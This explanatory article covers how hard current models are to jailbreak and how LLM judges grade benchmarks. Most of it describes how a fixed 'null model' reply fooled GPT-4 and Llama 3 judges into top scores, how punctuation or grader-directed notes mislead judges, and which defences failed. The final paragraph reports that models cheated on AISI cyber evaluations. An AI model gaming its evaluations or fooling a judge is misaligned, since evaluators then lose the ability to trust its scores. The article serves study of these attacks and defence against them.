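Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* that a few examples placed in the prompt could defeat the safety training and published defences of several open models of that time. They accepted that attackers might misuse the work, but argued that researchers need to understand weaknesses to fix them, and that defences must adapt as attacks improve.

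### How well safeguards hold now

Some leading models have become much harder to jailbreak since then. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading systems released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. AISI credits extra layers of protection, including better safety training and monitors that check conversations as they happen. It still found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested.

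The progress is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can cheaply train away such a model's refusals and switch off any monitor, and the developer can't repair their copy. Zheng's few-shot paper was mainly about open-weight models, so its warning still applies more to them than to closed systems.

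More capable models are not automatically safer. In AISI's data, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and the developer's effort seemed to matter more. A July 2026 test by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, was consistent with this. It attacked four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Passing one test doesn't make a model unbreakable. In February 2026, AISI had announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

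### How one model grades another

Researchers who test jailbreaks often collect far more replies than people can read, so they use another language model to decide which are harmful. Many benchmarks of general ability also rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. Chatbot Arena instead asks users to vote between the answers of two unnamed models, but a new model can wait weeks or months for enough votes. An LLM judge is quick and cheap, and developers can advertise a good score as soon as they release a model.

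AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions. For each one, the judge sees the new model's answer beside an answer from a fixed reference model, and gives a probability that the new answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

win rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Suppose there are five questions and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average is 0.56, so the win rate is 56%. Counting the questions on which the new model came out ahead would instead give three out of five, or 60%.

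Arena-Hard-Auto also compares each answer with a reference model's, using 500 questions. MT-Bench has 80 questions and no reference model, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

Judges tend to like long answers. In one comparison, GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 68% of the time and people 64%. A developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. To prevent this, AlpacaEval uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. Suppose the log-odds of winning are 0.8, of which 0.6 comes from length. The raw win rate is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%, and the length-controlled rate is 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 55%. The correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

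### A top score for a fixed reply

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested these three benchmarks with a null model, a program that gives the same reply to every question. It should score close to zero because the reply answers none of the questions. The team first tried replies that contained only self-praise or a request to win, and the judge, a version of GPT-4, gave them win rates below 1%.

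The researchers then wrote a reply to mislead the judge. The table compares the reply's scores with those of the best verified models up to October 2024.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

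The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, an unverified community entry had scored 78.5% with length control and 77.6% without, so the null model was slightly behind it on the raw score. The length correction helped the null model because its reply was short.

Zheng and colleagues developed the reply without using the benchmarks' own questions, so keeping those questions secret would not have stopped them. They also tailored replies to two open judges, both versions of Llama 3, and won about 95% of the time. The larger judge was easy to mislead even though it agreed with the majority of human graders on 68.8% of ordinary answers, about as often as GPT-4 (69.2%) and slightly more often than an individual person (65.7%).

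A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't necessarily mean good answers. But the experiment gives no evidence that any ranked developer cheated, and a surprisingly high score can have other causes. According to the results in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the community entry that beat the best verified model by 21 points was built on a version of Gemma 2 with only nine billion parameters. Its developers may have trained it towards the kind of answer the judge scores highly. The experiment's finding also applies only to benchmarks with an LLM judge, and not to tests with known answers, such as mathematics tests.

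### Countermeasures and the benchmarks' response

Zheng's team tested two defences. In the first, the benchmark's organisers keep the judge's real instructions private and publish only reworded versions. The researchers developed replies using four reworded versions, then tried the replies on a Llama 3 judge with the original instructions. The replies still reached a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%.

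The second was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and strange text designed to manipulate a judge often scores high. The researchers set the limit at the highest perplexity among the reference model's answers, so that the filter would reject none of them. An earlier version of the reply, which had a win rate of 76.8%, passed the filter. A stricter limit might have caught it but would also have rejected some genuine answers.

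Anyone who looked at the null model's submission would notice 805 identical replies, but a real cheat would vary the text. Zheng and colleagues warned that a cheat could use a language model to write subtler replies. They asked benchmark designers to add protections against deliberate cheating, such as specialised detectors, because existing controls on length and style were not enough.

AlpacaEval's maintainers added the null model to their leaderboard at the request of Zheng, who posted as xszheng2020 (2024) in *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*. Yann Dubois, a maintainer, said that such a submission would normally be unacceptable, but saw value in telling people about the problem. Pang argued that the team had followed the rules and that its entry might be more legitimate than those of models that had seen the test questions in training. Dubois accepted the entry on 23 October 2024 on condition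 that its name included "(adversarial)" and that anyone could inspect its reply.

This response was open, but it only labelled one entry and did not change the judge. Klu still lists the null model as the highest entry in the official results, which include no frontier models from 2026. AlpacaEval's website already warned that the benchmark was not a "gold-standard evaluation". Arena-Hard-Auto has changed more. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes a second version with new questions, newer judges and a control for style. It is unclear whether the null model influenced these changes, or whether they would stop a similar reply from scoring well.

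Leaderboards based on human votes can also be manipulated. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that, in a simulation of Chatbot Arena without bot protection, an attacker could change the rankings with roughly a thousand votes.

### Are LLM judges more reliable now?

Later work showed that misleading a judge can take much less effort. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o, acting as the judge, wrongly accepted answers made up only of punctuation in up to 35% of cases. The researchers also trained judges to resist such answers, and those judges accepted almost none.

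Some newer judges resist crude manipulation without special training. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on incorrect answers with added text aimed at the grader, such as a note claiming that the answer had already been verified. A Claude Haiku model's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, apparently because it counted the note against the answer. The same note fooled a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, 77.3% of the time.

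In 2024, an early reply that misled GPT-4 barely worked on the smaller Llama 3 judges until Zheng's team tailored it to them. The team suspected that GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was better at following instructions. The newer result suggests that this no longer holds in general. But the notes were standard passages, so a reply tailored to a particular judge might still succeed.

Judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them, and the usual way of checking them can hide this. Developers often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, but some of that agreement is luck. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments and used Cohen's kappa to correct for it:

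κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a person each choose the first answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of questions by chance. An agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of 0.35/0.5, or 0.7.

On human comparisons from MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.511. That was the highest kappa of the 21 judges, all of which had a gap of 34 to 41 points between the two measures. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Gemini's two figures would require chance agreement of 69%, which is implausibly high for the fairly balanced labels the researchers describe. Ties may explain some of the gap, because the simple agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa probably includes them.

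The judges varied widely on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Kappa ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model, to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed it every pair in both orders. It gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still be biased by the order of the answers.

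Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 judges. Even GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, showed almost none, so the change may be due as much to the instructions they gave the judges as to progress in the models.

Automatic judges can be unreliable at deciding whether a jailbreak has worked. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one judge flagged 6,642 replies from four open models as harmful, but people who checked them found that only 1,437 were. Four other safety judges, tested on a balanced sample of these replies, did only slightly better than chance on average. Because the first judge had flagged every reply in the sample, it contained unusually many difficult cases, and accuracy on ordinary replies is probably higher.

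Such errors can still greatly inflate an attack's reported success. If a judge counts 80% of attempts as successful but is right about only half of those, the true figure is 40%. The inflation is especially large for attacks that generate many replies and keep the one that looks most harmful, because every extra reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Zheng's few-shot paper also relied on automatic grading, but its attack was not among the five that *Coin Flip* tested, so it is unclear whether its success rates are too high.

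Models can also cheat on a test without help from their developers. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to examine how a model earned its score, even when the developer is honest and the test has no LLM judge.
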